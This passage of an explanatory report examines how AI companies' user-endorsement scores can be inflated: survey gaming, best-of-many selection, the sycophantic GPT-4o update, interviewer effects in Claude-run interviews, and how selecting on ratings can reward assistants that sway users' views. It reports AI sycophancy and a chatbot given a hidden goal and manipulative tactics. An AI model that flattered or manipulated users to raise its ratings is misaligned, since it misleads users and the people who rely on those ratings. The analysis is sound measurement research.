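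The question also needs testing on a few people before it goes to thousands. Pew Research Center (2025) pretests every questionnaire it uses. Before launching its question about returning, Meta interviewed eight people about what they thought the question meant, which video they had in mind and how they chose an answer. Interviews about the question above should check what people understand by "good for you". If some are thinking about their output at work and others about their sleep, the company needs to reword the question.

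## When the endorsement score becomes a target

The invented company reported a figure of 88% when the true one was 50%, though nobody had tried to raise it. Now suppose the product team's bonuses or a launch depend on the figure, or the chief executive wants to quote it in an interview. Moving the pop-up so that it followed a good exchange raised the figure from 82% to 88% and might have taken a programmer an afternoon, whereas making the assistant good for six more users in every hundred could take a year.

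This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes two versions of it. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's own version is more exact than the popular one. It is about a statistical regularity, which here is the link between the score and endorsement. If nobody's pay or plans depend on the survey, and the company runs it the same way each time, a higher score usually means that more users endorse their use. Once people want a higher score for its own sake, they look for the easiest ways to raise it. Many of these don't change endorsement, so the link weakens. It may not disappear, a possibility the popular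 version leaves out. How much it weakens depends largely on how easy the shortcuts are compared with improving the product.

The shortcuts fall into three groups. A company can coach respondents or filter out the unhappy ones. It can try several survey designs and keep the one that produces the highest score. Or it can change the product in ways that raise the score without benefiting the user.

### Begging for a ten

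The best-documented cases of coaching and filtering involve the Net Promoter Score. Companies ask customers to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they are to recommend the business. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, so it runs from −100 to 100. At least two-thirds of the 1,000 largest American companies use it, and many link some employees' pay to it.

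*The simple metric that's taking over big business* (Colvin, 2020) describes how staff and customers game an endorsement score. Car salesmen ask buyers for a 10, saying they won't otherwise be able to feed their children. A former Hewlett Packard Enterprise manager who wrote a book on the score calls this "the rule rather than the exception" in American car sales. Some buyers have learned to offer a 10 in return for another $500 off. Some managers colour the 9 and 10 green and everything below 7 red. Others tell phone staff to invite callers to a survey, and the staff don't invite the angry ones. At one telecoms company, shop workers replaced a customer's phone number with their own, received the survey by text, gave themselves a 10 and changed the number back.

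Bain & Company, the consulting firm that developed the score, also describes a call centre manager who surveyed only customers whose cases had ended in their favour. Staff at the car rental firm Enterprise call this kind of gaming "speeding", and can be sacked for it.

These are anecdotes, mostly from consultants and managers who work with the score, and they don't show how common each trick is. But the score's inventor, Fred Reichheld, also writes in Bain & Company's *The Dubious Argument Against NPS* that making the score the objective "simply leads to gaming and manipulation", and that the pay of frontline staff should almost never depend on it. He has an interest in blaming the score's users rather than the score itself, but the example of the car salesmen supports his claim.

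An AI company's software can filter who gets surveyed more thoroughly than a call centre could, even with no salesman beside the user. Suppose the invented company stops showing its survey to anyone who has clicked thumbs-down in the past week, on the grounds that annoyed people shouldn't be bothered with a pop-up. If that removes 5 of the 10 remaining noes and none of the 75 yeses, reported endorsement rises from 88% to 94%.

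### Review gating and American law

Businesses that depend on public reviews use a similar filter, called review gating. They find out privately which customers are happy, then invite only those customers to post a review.

American law is less clear about gating than about fake reviews. A federal rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. In published answers to businesses' questions, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff say that the rule doesn't specifically ban requesting reviews only from customers who seem happy, but that doing so could violate the FTC Act, the older and broader law against deceptive practices. Businesses may pay for reviews as long as they neither state nor imply that the review must be positive. For example, a business would break the rule by offering a $5 coupon in exchange for a response to "Tell us how much you loved your visit."

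NADA, the American car dealers' association, gives its members a stricter warning. The rule protects businesses that send general invitations to their customers. A dealer who invites only happy customers to get praise loses that protection and, in the association's view, could be violating the rule.

Enforcement has begun, mainly against cruder conduct. Inside Privacy reports that the commission took its first public step under the rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. In 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement supposed to make children taller. According to the National Law Review, the complaint accused them of offering incentives for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones.

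An AI company's private survey probably falls outside the reviews rule, which covers evaluations published on review sites and testimonials used in advertising. If the company advertises "94% of users say it's good for them" after filtering out complainers, the general law on deception is more likely to apply.

### The best of twenty surveys

A team can also inflate its score without excluding or pressuring any users. Suppose it tests 20 versions of its survey, with small changes in wording, colour and timing, and shows each to a different random sample of 600 users. Suppose also that the changes have no effect, so 60% of users would say yes whichever version they saw.

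The 20 results will still differ, because each sample contains a slightly different mix of people. The standard error, which is the typical size of this random variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 600), or 2 percentage points. Most versions will score between 58% and 62%, a few will land further out, and the team keeps the highest. On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard errors above the centre:

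expected best result = 60 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 63.7%

The team has gained almost 4 points, and everyone involved has been honest. The gain grows with the number of versions, though ever more slowly:

| Versions tried | Expected best result when the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% |
| 20 | 63.7% |
| 100 | 65.0% |

The usual margin of error is calculated for a single survey, so it doesn't account for choosing the highest score from several. About 40% of the time, the highest score from 20 surveys will be so high that its 95% margin of error excludes the true figure.

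If the team reruns the winning version on new people, the luck disappears and the result falls back to about 60%. But a rerun can't remove a bias built into the winning version. Suppose the wording and timing do matter, and the 20 versions have true rates that vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected best result is then 66.7%. On a rerun it falls to about 64.7% and stays there, because the team has found a version that reliably draws more yeses from the same users.

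Scores from real survey methods can differ by far more than 3 points. Bain & Company describes a restaurant chain whose Net Promoter Score was almost 40 when a researcher questioned customers as they left, and −39 when another team emailed a broader group. Anyone who could choose between those methods after seeing both results could raise the reported score by almost 79 points.

AI companies have had a similar choice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private models before its Llama 4 release in 2025. Companies could see the private scores and publish only the one they preferred. In the researchers' simulation, picking the best of 20 variants added about 50 points to a score of around 1,200. The researchers also entered the same model twice under different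 names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena, which runs the ranking, replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the two identical models had overlapping margins of error. They did, so the 17-point gap was probably luck, but a company that publishes only the higher score gets to keep the luck until enough new votes arrive. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product.)

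Arena's policy has since moved closer to what the critics wanted. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several private variants, but a score earned before release stays marked preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

Arena's best argument is that a company choosing among 27 models may find a better one, which would benefit users. A team choosing among 20 surveys can't argue this, because all 20 are about the same assistant, and picking the survey with the highest score can't make that assistant any better for users.

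### Publishing only the good news

Selective publication produces the same error even with one survey design. Suppose the true rate stays at 60%, and a company runs the same well-made survey every quarter but publishes a result only when it beats the last one published. After 20 quarters, the latest published figure is the best of 20 results, which again averages 63.7%. Outsiders would see slow, steady improvement over five years, even though the product had stayed the same.

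Companies report the Net Promoter Score in much the same way. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 150 mentions of the score by 50 large American companies in their 2018 calls with investors, according to the research firm MeasuringU. *Why Net Promoter Score is past its prime* (strategy+business, 2019) summarises the newspaper's findings by saying that the score "somehow, magically, never declines". Some of those companies had no doubt improved, but a chief executive whose score has just fallen can leave it out of the call.

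Reichheld and his co-authors complain in the Harvard Business Review that companies report their scores to investors without saying which customers they surveyed, how many replied or whether a particular transaction triggered the question. To detect selective publication, a reader would also need to know how many surveys the company ran and what the others found.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Changing the product to raise the score is harder to detect, because the survey itself can be sound. The clearest public example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. That case involved thumbs-up ratings, preferences and return visits, but a company could make the same mistake with an endorsement score.

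OpenAI explained a week later how it trains such updates. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them on things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these signals, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company called this an early assessment and didn't quantify any change's contribution.

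OpenAI then released the update because it had done well in an A/B test, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. The update had also done well on the company's standard tests, but none of these measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

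*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and chosen a handful for the A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

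Here too the company chose the best of several versions, but luck may have had little to do with the result, because HH probably was the version users liked most. The numbers were accurate, but the company drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained at once that the assistant was calling them geniuses. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. (The people who complained loudest were no more a random sample than the people who click thumbs-up. They noticed a fault that the averages had hidden, but their anger doesn't show what most users thought.)

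OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and even when A/B results looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try new versions early and to describe known limitations when announcing updates. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would look for ways to give users more say over the assistant's default behaviour.

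The rollback restored a version that OpenAI described as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was itself one of the updates that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than older versions. GPT-5, which was less validating, replaced it as the default in August 2025. In OpenAI's own targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, as reported in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026).

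Some users found the new model cold, and the pressure to please them returned. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then users could pick a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

A year later, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users thought the flattery was as bad as ever, although the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) devotes a section to sycophancy and finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. GPT-4o's flattery already violated the Spec in force in April 2025, so the problem can't have been the lack of a written rule.

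### Gaming that nobody intends

It may seem unfair to call it gaming when nobody meant to cheat. The shop workers who texted themselves a 10 knew they were cheating, but the people at OpenAI apparently thought they were releasing a better assistant.

A misleading endorsement score of 63.7% misinforms readers about how many users endorse an assistant just as badly whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. Intent does matter when deciding whom to punish, since American courts can impose civil penalties under the reviews rule only for knowing violations.

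Intent is also hard to find in many of these cases. Colvin describes a car insurer that wanted feedback on how it handled claims and surveyed only customers whose claims it had paid, because payment meant the process was over. This excluded everyone whose claim the insurer had refused. A Bain partner gives it as an example of an error made "with the best of intentions".

A survey team could do the same over a year of small decisions. In March it stops showing the pop-up in the middle of tasks, because people find that annoying, and the score goes up. In June it tries a shorter question and the score goes down, so it restores the old one. In September it tries a friendlier introduction and the score goes up, so it keeps the new version. Each decision has a decent reason, but the team has kept every change that helped the score and undone the one that hurt it. If software runs the tests and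 automatically shows more people whichever version scores best, the team may end up with a flattering survey that no person chose.

It's therefore more useful to ask the team how many versions they tried, and whether they would have kept the September introduction if the score had fallen. Asking whether anyone manipulated the results would reveal nothing, since they could truthfully say no.

### When a higher score means a better product

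Companies set targets because targets often work. Enterprise measured customer loyalty at each branch, and according to Bain & Company this made staff more responsive to complaints. The Canadian bank Scotiabank made more than a million calls to customers after adopting the Net Promoter Score. At the broker Charles Schwab, the top-scoring tenth of branches grew 30% faster than the whole network. However, branches in prosperous towns might have had happier customers and faster growth anyway, and Bain sells advice on using the score. Still, an AI company that ignored its users' ratings for fear of Goodhart's law would miss many real faults.

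So a rising score may well be good news, but the company first needs to rule out chance. If two surveys of 600 people find 60% and then 64%, luck alone would produce a rise at least that large about 8% of the time. The company also needs to have invited the same kinds of people at the same points and asked them the same question, and to have settled all this before seeing the second result. The rise should also appear among people whose answers weren't used to choose the new version, which the held-out surveys in a later section are meant to check.

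Bain tests whether customers' scores match their later behaviour, such as staying, spending more and referring friends. Reichheld and his co-authors now recommend pairing the score with "earned growth", a measure based on audited revenue from all customers, because employees can't raise revenue by begging customers for it. These checks suit a company that wants to know if its customers are loyal, but they are poor checks on endorsement, because the person who talked to bots all night was also a loyal, paying customer. An AI company would do better to use measures its team has no incentive to raise, such as what former users say and how often people regret following the assistant's advice.

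A rise in endorsement is also easier to trust when it occurs mainly among the users an improvement was meant to help. Suppose the company fixes a fault that made its assistant lose track of long documents, and endorsement goes from 60% to 66%. If most of the gain comes from people who work with long documents, the fix is the likely cause. If endorsement rose just as much among people who never upload documents, the company should check whether something about the survey changed.

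## When the assistant asks about itself

A company can have the assistant ask users what they think of it, rather than asking through a pop-up or an email. A user who has just finished a cover letter with the assistant's help would then answer the assistant directly, in the same window.

An interviewer effect is a change in people's answers caused by who asks the questions or how they behave while asking. When an assistant asks users about itself, the interviewer is also the thing being judged. Diners who found the service slow will often tell the waiter that everything was fine, because saying otherwise is awkward. It is less clear that people feel awkward about criticising software.

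### Politeness to a computer

In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people rate a computer more favourably when that computer asks for the rating. In the first of two studies, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then answered questions about how well it had performed. One group answered on the same computer, another on a second, identical computer, and a third on paper. People who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less. The second study found the same pattern with computers that spoke.

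The identical second computer controls for the possibility that people give higher ratings on a screen than on paper. If they did, both computer groups would have given high ratings.

But the experiment had only about ten people in each group, so two groups had to differ by nearly one standard deviation for the difference to be statistically significant. Chance often inflates significant results from studies this small, so the real effect was probably smaller than the measured one.

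Later attempts to find related effects failed. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) could not reproduce the result with a robot, and Heyselaar (2023) found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it becomes ordinary. That would explain why the effect appeared in the 1990s, when a computer that asked for feedback was a novelty, but not later, when such requests had become routine. It's also possible that the effect was never as strong as it looked, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a failed replication more than 20 years later.

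AI assistants are newer than desktop computers and write much more like people, so on Heyselaar's account users might be polite to them for now. Nobody seems to have repeated the 1999 experiment with a current assistant. If politeness wears off, a company whose assistant runs its surveys could see measured endorsement fall as users get used to the assistant, even though their opinions haven't changed.

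The invented company could run the test itself by randomly assigning users to give their opinion to its own assistant, to the same model presented as a polling firm's interviewer, or to a plain form. Suppose 74%, 70% and 64% of these groups, respectively, endorse their use. The 4-point gap between the two interviewers would be the effect of being asked by the assistant being judged, and the 6-point gap between the polling firm's interviewer and the form would be the effect of holding a conversation. The company would need about 2,000 people in each group to detect a 4-point gap reliably.

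### Being frank about oneself and about the interviewer

People may also give better answers to a machine, because they often tell machines things they would hide from a person. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed software controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a human did. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who chose to talk to an AI expected it to be less judgemental.

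A user who will tell an assistant about their drinking may still not tell it that it gives bad advice. A machine is easy to confide in because it seems unlikely to think less of the user. That doesn't help if the user feels rude criticising it or wonders what the company will do with the complaint. Confiding might even make criticism harder if the user feels closer to the assistant afterwards.

Some people do criticise an assistant while talking to it. In December 2025, Claude conducted the interviews that Anthropic later used to score productivity gains. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) quotes one user from South Korea, who had talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult patch in the friendship. The user told Claude that this was "a stupid choice" and that it had cost them the friend. They clearly refused to endorse their own use, and said so to the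 assistant they had used, but we can't tell from this case how many others held back.

*Interview with Claude* (2025) is a transcript that another participant, a visual effects artist, posted online. They talked openly about having ADHD and being short of money, accused Anthropic's staff of hubris, and asked whether a single mother doing data entry was redundant. Yet they expressed only gratitude for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which they called "he". Perhaps they had no complaints about it, but an interview can draw out fierce criticism of a company and of AI in general without testing whether people would criticise the assistant in front of them.

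### How Claude came to interview its users

Anthropic (2025) introduced the tool, Anthropic Interviewer, with a pilot study of 1,250 professionals recruited through websites for paid online tasks. Staff gave Claude the research goals and their hypotheses about each group, and Claude drafted a plan that human researchers edited. It then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts. Research teams often withhold their hypotheses from human interviewers so that the interviewers can't steer people towards them.

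On a seven-point scale, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or higher, and about half gave it a 7. These ratings are hard to interpret because the pilot had no comparison group randomly assigned to a human interviewer or a written questionnaire. Anthropic lists "demand characteristics", meaning cues about what answers the researchers expect, among the pilot's limitations. Participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which could have changed their answers.

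The pilot also offers a rough check on whether people describe their use accurately. In it, 65% of participants said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's data on real Claude conversations, the split was nearly even, at 47% and 49%. The first pair of figures counts people and the second counts tasks, and the participants weren't necessarily typical Claude users. But the company accepts that people may see their use as more collaborative than it is, which would be an error in the flattering direction.

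After the pilot, Anthropic opened a second study to its own users for one week. According to the original announcement, a pop-up invited people with Free, Pro or Max accounts at least two weeks old. This left out business accounts and newcomers, although the write-up describes the invitation as going to everyone with a Claude.ai account. The published analysis covers 80,508 people in 159 countries, who answered in 70 languages.

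Besides the visual effects artist, at least three participants posted their transcripts: the writer of *anthropic research subject #80,508*, austegard.com, in *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*, and the writer of *what the ai*. All four interviews follow the same order:

1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI help you with?
3. What larger hope lies behind that?
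4. When has AI felt like a step towards that vision?
5. How might AI develop in ways that go against your vision or your values?
6. A return to something the person said earlier, with an offer to stop there.
7. Is there anything else we should know?

Claude then sorted the answers into categories. It assigned each person one main hope but every concern they had raised. The company reports that 81% said yes when asked if AI had ever taken a step towards their vision. This figure is the sum of six benefit categories, the largest of which was productivity at 32%. The other 18.9% went into a seventh category, "AI hasn't delivered".

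The 81% comes from a question about whether any AI product had ever helped with one particular hope, so it is not an endorsement rate. *anthropic research subject #80,508* is by someone who had used Claude Code to plan a new feature for an app and called this one of the most exciting moments of building it. A couple of years before the interview, during a stressful illness, the same person had confided in a chatbot that encouraged them to keep dwelling on their insecurities, and they spent several days in a bad state. A yes to question 4 records only the help with the app, not the earlier experience with the chatbot.

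### What the conversation did to the answers

Anthropic gives the wording of question 4 as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" In all four transcripts, Claude instead began "Can you tell me about a time" and asked about work with AI that had felt like such a step. Someone who has had no such experience can answer the published question with "no", but Claude's wording assumes they have had one, so they must tell the interviewer that its question doesn't apply.

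One of the four did. austegard.com wanted an AI that would store and connect all their ideas, and replied "not in the way I'm asking for". They added that Claude regularly helped with the question at hand, but that its memory feature was more of a hindrance. Claude summarised this fairly and moved on. The seven published categories add up to 100%, so this mixed answer presumably had to be counted as either a benefit or a failure, unless Anthropic left it out.

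Claude asked the question in almost the same words all four times, which suggests that the wording came from the script. But four volunteers can't represent all users, and Claude may have asked it differently elsewhere, especially in other languages.

A conversation also differs from a form because each answer shapes the next question. This needn't cause trouble. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built an open-source platform on which an AI interviews thousands of people about matters such as how they make decisions, and compared its work with that of human experts. The AI isn't the subject of those interviews. When it is, a follow-up can bias the record by inviting people with good news to add more of it. After the visual effects artist and the writer of *what the ai* had each described a success, Claude asked what made AI "particularly good for that". It never asked austegard.com, who had no success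 to report, what made AI particularly bad.

Follow-ups can also correct a mistake. The visual effects artist answered question 4 with a story about starting a rendering job from a plane, and at first mentioned only the remote connection. Claude asked what part AI had played and learned that Claude Code had found the right file when the artist couldn't remember its name, which a form would have missed.

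The order and wording of the questions may also have affected one of the study's main findings. Anthropic concludes that people's accounts of benefits rest mostly on experience, while accounts of harms are more often predictions. For example, 91% of those who mentioned benefits for learning had seen some, compared with 46% of those who worried that AI would weaken people's thinking. But question 4 asks about a past experience, while question 5 asks how AI might develop. Only one of the four transcripts shows Claude going on to ask whether the person had already experienced the harm they feared. Some of the difference would appear even if benefits and harms were equally common. The wording can't explain all of it, because 79% of those who complained that unreliable AI leads to bad decisions had experienced the problem themselves.

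Claude also praised people's answers, calling one "beautifully articulated" and another "a powerful vision". It was just as warm about criticism, telling the visual effects artist that the research needed to capture exactly this kind of perspective. So it rewarded people for talking, whatever they said about AI. We can't tell from the transcripts whether a friendly conversation makes people kinder about AI.

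Claude also restated what people had said, and sometimes asked "Does that sound right?" People who tend to agree with survey statements may also agree with a summary that makes them sound more enthusiastic than they are. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* describes an experiment that could separate these influences. It randomly assigned people to a survey with no follow-up questions, one where a chatbot asked them to confirm its understanding, or one where the chatbot asked them to elaborate or stay on topic. A company could use the same design with an endorsement question to see which kind of follow-up changes people's answers.

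The interviewer's control over when the interview ends can also affect what gets recorded. In each transcript, Claude offered to finish before asking its last question. The writer's account of the chatbot and the bad few days came in reply to that question, so their most serious complaint would have gone unrecorded if they had closed the window when Claude offered to stop.

An assistant could also draw on past conversations selectively. It might open by recalling a job application that went well and leave out tax advice that went badly, and few users would notice the omission. None of the four transcripts shows Claude doing this, and it began each interview by asking what the person had last used a chatbot for. *anthropic research subject #80,508* still reports that the interview felt no different from an ordinary chat with Claude. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says that it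 may analyse one person's answers to several studies together. The analysis happens after the conversation, so it can reveal changes of mind without affecting what anyone says.

### Sample, interviewer and classifier

Three separate errors could affect the 81%, and correcting one would leave the other two in place.

The first comes from the sample. The pop-up missed people who had given up on Claude, and Anthropic dropped anyone who hadn't answered the question about concerns, which removed people who lost patience partway through the survey. If one in 50 eligible account holders took part, the worst-case bounds on the share of all account holders for whom AI had taken such a step would run from about 2% to more than 99%.

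The second error comes from the interviewer, and it can't be estimated from the study because Claude interviewed everybody. Giving a plain form to a few thousand randomly chosen participants would have shown how much the conversation affected answers. A second comparison group, with an interviewer that people didn't associate with Claude, would have tested whether participants were being polite to Claude.

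Anthropic argues that its interview didn't produce the results. Many participants mentioned both a benefit and the matching harm, which could have happened just because Claude asked about good things and then bad. But in that case, the company argues, the link should be about equally strong for every topic. Instead, people who mentioned the benefit were 1.6 times as likely to mention the harm for some topics and 3 times as likely for others. This is a good argument about differences between topics, but it doesn't rule out bias in the 81% figure, because an interviewer that nudged everyone equally towards a success story would raise the total without changing those differences.

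The third error comes from the classifier. If it makes mistakes, the reported rate is:

reported rate = true rate × share of real yeses it recognises + (1 − true rate) × share of other answers it counts as yes

Suppose that 75% of the participants had really described a step towards their vision, and that Claude recognised 98% of those. If it also counted 30% of the remaining answers as yes, the reported rate would be 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 81%. These error rates are invented, but mixed answers like austegard.com's are easy to misread. A classifier given the whole conversation might also attribute the interviewer's words to the participant. In the visual effects artist's transcript, Claude, not the artist, called the rescued rendering job "a perfect example" of AI making up for a poor memory.

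Classifier error is the easiest of the three to measure. People could estimate the true rate among participants to within about 4 points by reading 400 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing Claude's verdicts.

The day after publication, Anthropic narrowed one of the study's claims, changing "67% of people view AI positively" to say that 67% of interviewees had expressed net positive sentiment. The 81% figure needs narrowing too, because it is the share of people who accepted an invitation from Claude's maker, stayed for the question about concerns and gave an answer that Claude classified as a yes.

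### What the interviews are good for

Interviews like these are much better at finding out what people hope for and fear than at measuring how many people share each hope or fear. One believable account is enough to show that a harm exists and should be included in the next survey. A company that writes a fixed list of harms will include job losses and false information, but it may not think of the freelancer in France who works faster and has no more time to rest. Anthropic found enough accounts like this to measure "illusory productivity", which 18% of participants raised. People also described other harms, including a student's shame at earning excellent grades with answers they had only memorised, and a graduate student's feeling that confiding in Claude had become an emotional affair.

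The percentages attached to these themes are less useful. About 11% mentioned loneliness, compulsive use or similar worries, but the other 89% may include people with the same problem who talked about their jobs instead, so 11% is not a rate for all users. (Anthropic has separately surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov, a method that also reaches people who have never used Claude.)

Anthropic's next study, *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026), came closer to asking about endorsement. It opens with the question of whether AI is good for the people who use it. It found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a summary on a Chinese news site, reports that the study covered 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again six months later. As before, Claude judged people's attitudes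 from what they said in interviews, and it rated 80% of them as positive.

The study also compared what people said in conversation with how they rated themselves. In interviews about skills, 80% said they had improved a skill or learned a new one. But among those who returned after six months, the average rating of their own competence fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only statistically significant decline among four wellbeing measures. The drop was three times as large among people aged 18 to 24. Both results can be true, since someone may learn to build an app with AI and feel less able to write an essay without it. Most people can think of one skill that has improved when asked, but a rating of their overall competence also includes the skills they have stopped practising.

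## When the assistant changes what its users say

A company could fix every error described so far and still publish a misleading figure. Suppose it finds all 1,000 people in the invented group, including those who left, has an outside interviewer ask them a balanced question at a sensible time, and everyone answers sincerely. The survey should find that 500 endorse their use. But if the assistant has spent six months persuading 100 of the other 500 that it is doing them good when it isn't, the survey finds 60% instead of 50%. Surveying more people can't correct this, because everyone in the group has already answered.

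An assistant might do this by accident. There is also an argument that companies will tend to produce assistants that do it:

1. Using an assistant changes some of its users' opinions.
2. Those opinions include, directly or indirectly, their opinion of the assistant.
3. The company trains the assistant on users' answers, or keeps the versions that get the best ones.
4. The company therefore ends up favouring whatever raises the answers, including changes in the users.

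The third step already describes real practice, as OpenAI's April 2025 update showed. It wouldn't apply to a company that never let its endorsement survey affect the product. That company's assistant would still influence people, but the survey wouldn't select for that influence.

### Why selection rewards influence

A simple model treats each user's answer as a sum:

answer = judgement without the influence + influence + noise

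The first term is what the user would say about the same help if the assistant had not changed how they judge it. The second is the change that the assistant's behaviour makes to that answer. Noise covers passing moods, misread questions and other things that push answers up about as often as down.

A large random sample averages out almost all the noise but not the influence, because one assistant is pushing many people in the same direction. Random sampling guarantees only that the people surveyed resemble the whole population, and here the whole population has changed. In the example above, the average judgement is 50% and the average influence is 10 points, so even a perfect sample would give 60%.

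Now suppose the company is choosing between two new versions. One helps people more and would raise endorsement from 50% to 53%. The other is no more useful than the current version, but it talks about users' progress in a way that would raise their reported endorsement to 55%. The company compares the scores and releases the second.

How often this happens depends on how much versions differ in each respect. Suppose a company tests 20 versions whose real benefits vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and whose influence varies, independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. It surveys enough people to make noise negligible. By the earlier calculation for the best of 20 surveys, the winner will score about 4.2 points above average. The share of that gain due to influence is:

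(spread of influence)² / [(spread of benefit)² + (spread of influence)²] = 4 / 5

So about 3.3 of the 4.2 points come from influence and 0.8 from a better product. If the two spreads were swapped, four fifths of the gain would come from a better product. Selection therefore produces some influence whenever versions differ in how they influence people, but influence isn't necessarily most of the gain. The problem probably grows as a product matures and easy improvements run out.

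An incentive to influence people also doesn't guarantee that a system will do so. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation, point out that a system may never find a way to influence people if it has too little data or training. It may also gain little from trying if its outputs barely affect anyone. It therefore matters how easily assistants change people's minds.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

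In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, running on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made its suggestions favorable to social media for one group and critical of it for the other.

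Everyone then took a survey. Of the people who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by 0.19 standard deviations. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant, so they weren't simply letting the software write for them.

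Participants also rated the assistant well. Among those whose views it supported, 84% called it knowledgeable and only 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose views it contradicted, 30% noticed the imbalance, but more than half still called it balanced and reasonable.

Only about a third of the people who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of the others, thought it had affected their argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of its influence. But a rise from 35% to 45% requires only one person in ten to change their mind, so many of those who denied any influence may have been right. Asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour can also overstate its influence because, as Carroll and colleagues note, the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

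The same laboratory published a larger follow-up in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots did little to reduce the assistant's influence.

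The effect extends to simple perceptual judgements. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% when it matched. The AI was biased, although deferring to software trained for the task may be sensible in general.

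These experiments support the first step of the argument, but the writing assistants were much more one-sided than a company would normally allow, and the 2023 study measured opinions within minutes. The experiments also don't show whether an assistant can change what people think of it.

### Good ratings for a chatbot with a hidden goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, recorded what people thought of a chatbot that had been trying to change their minds. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an initial view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side.

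The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting people to choose the riskier of two investment funds. In one group, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it was instructed not to deceive people or make things up.

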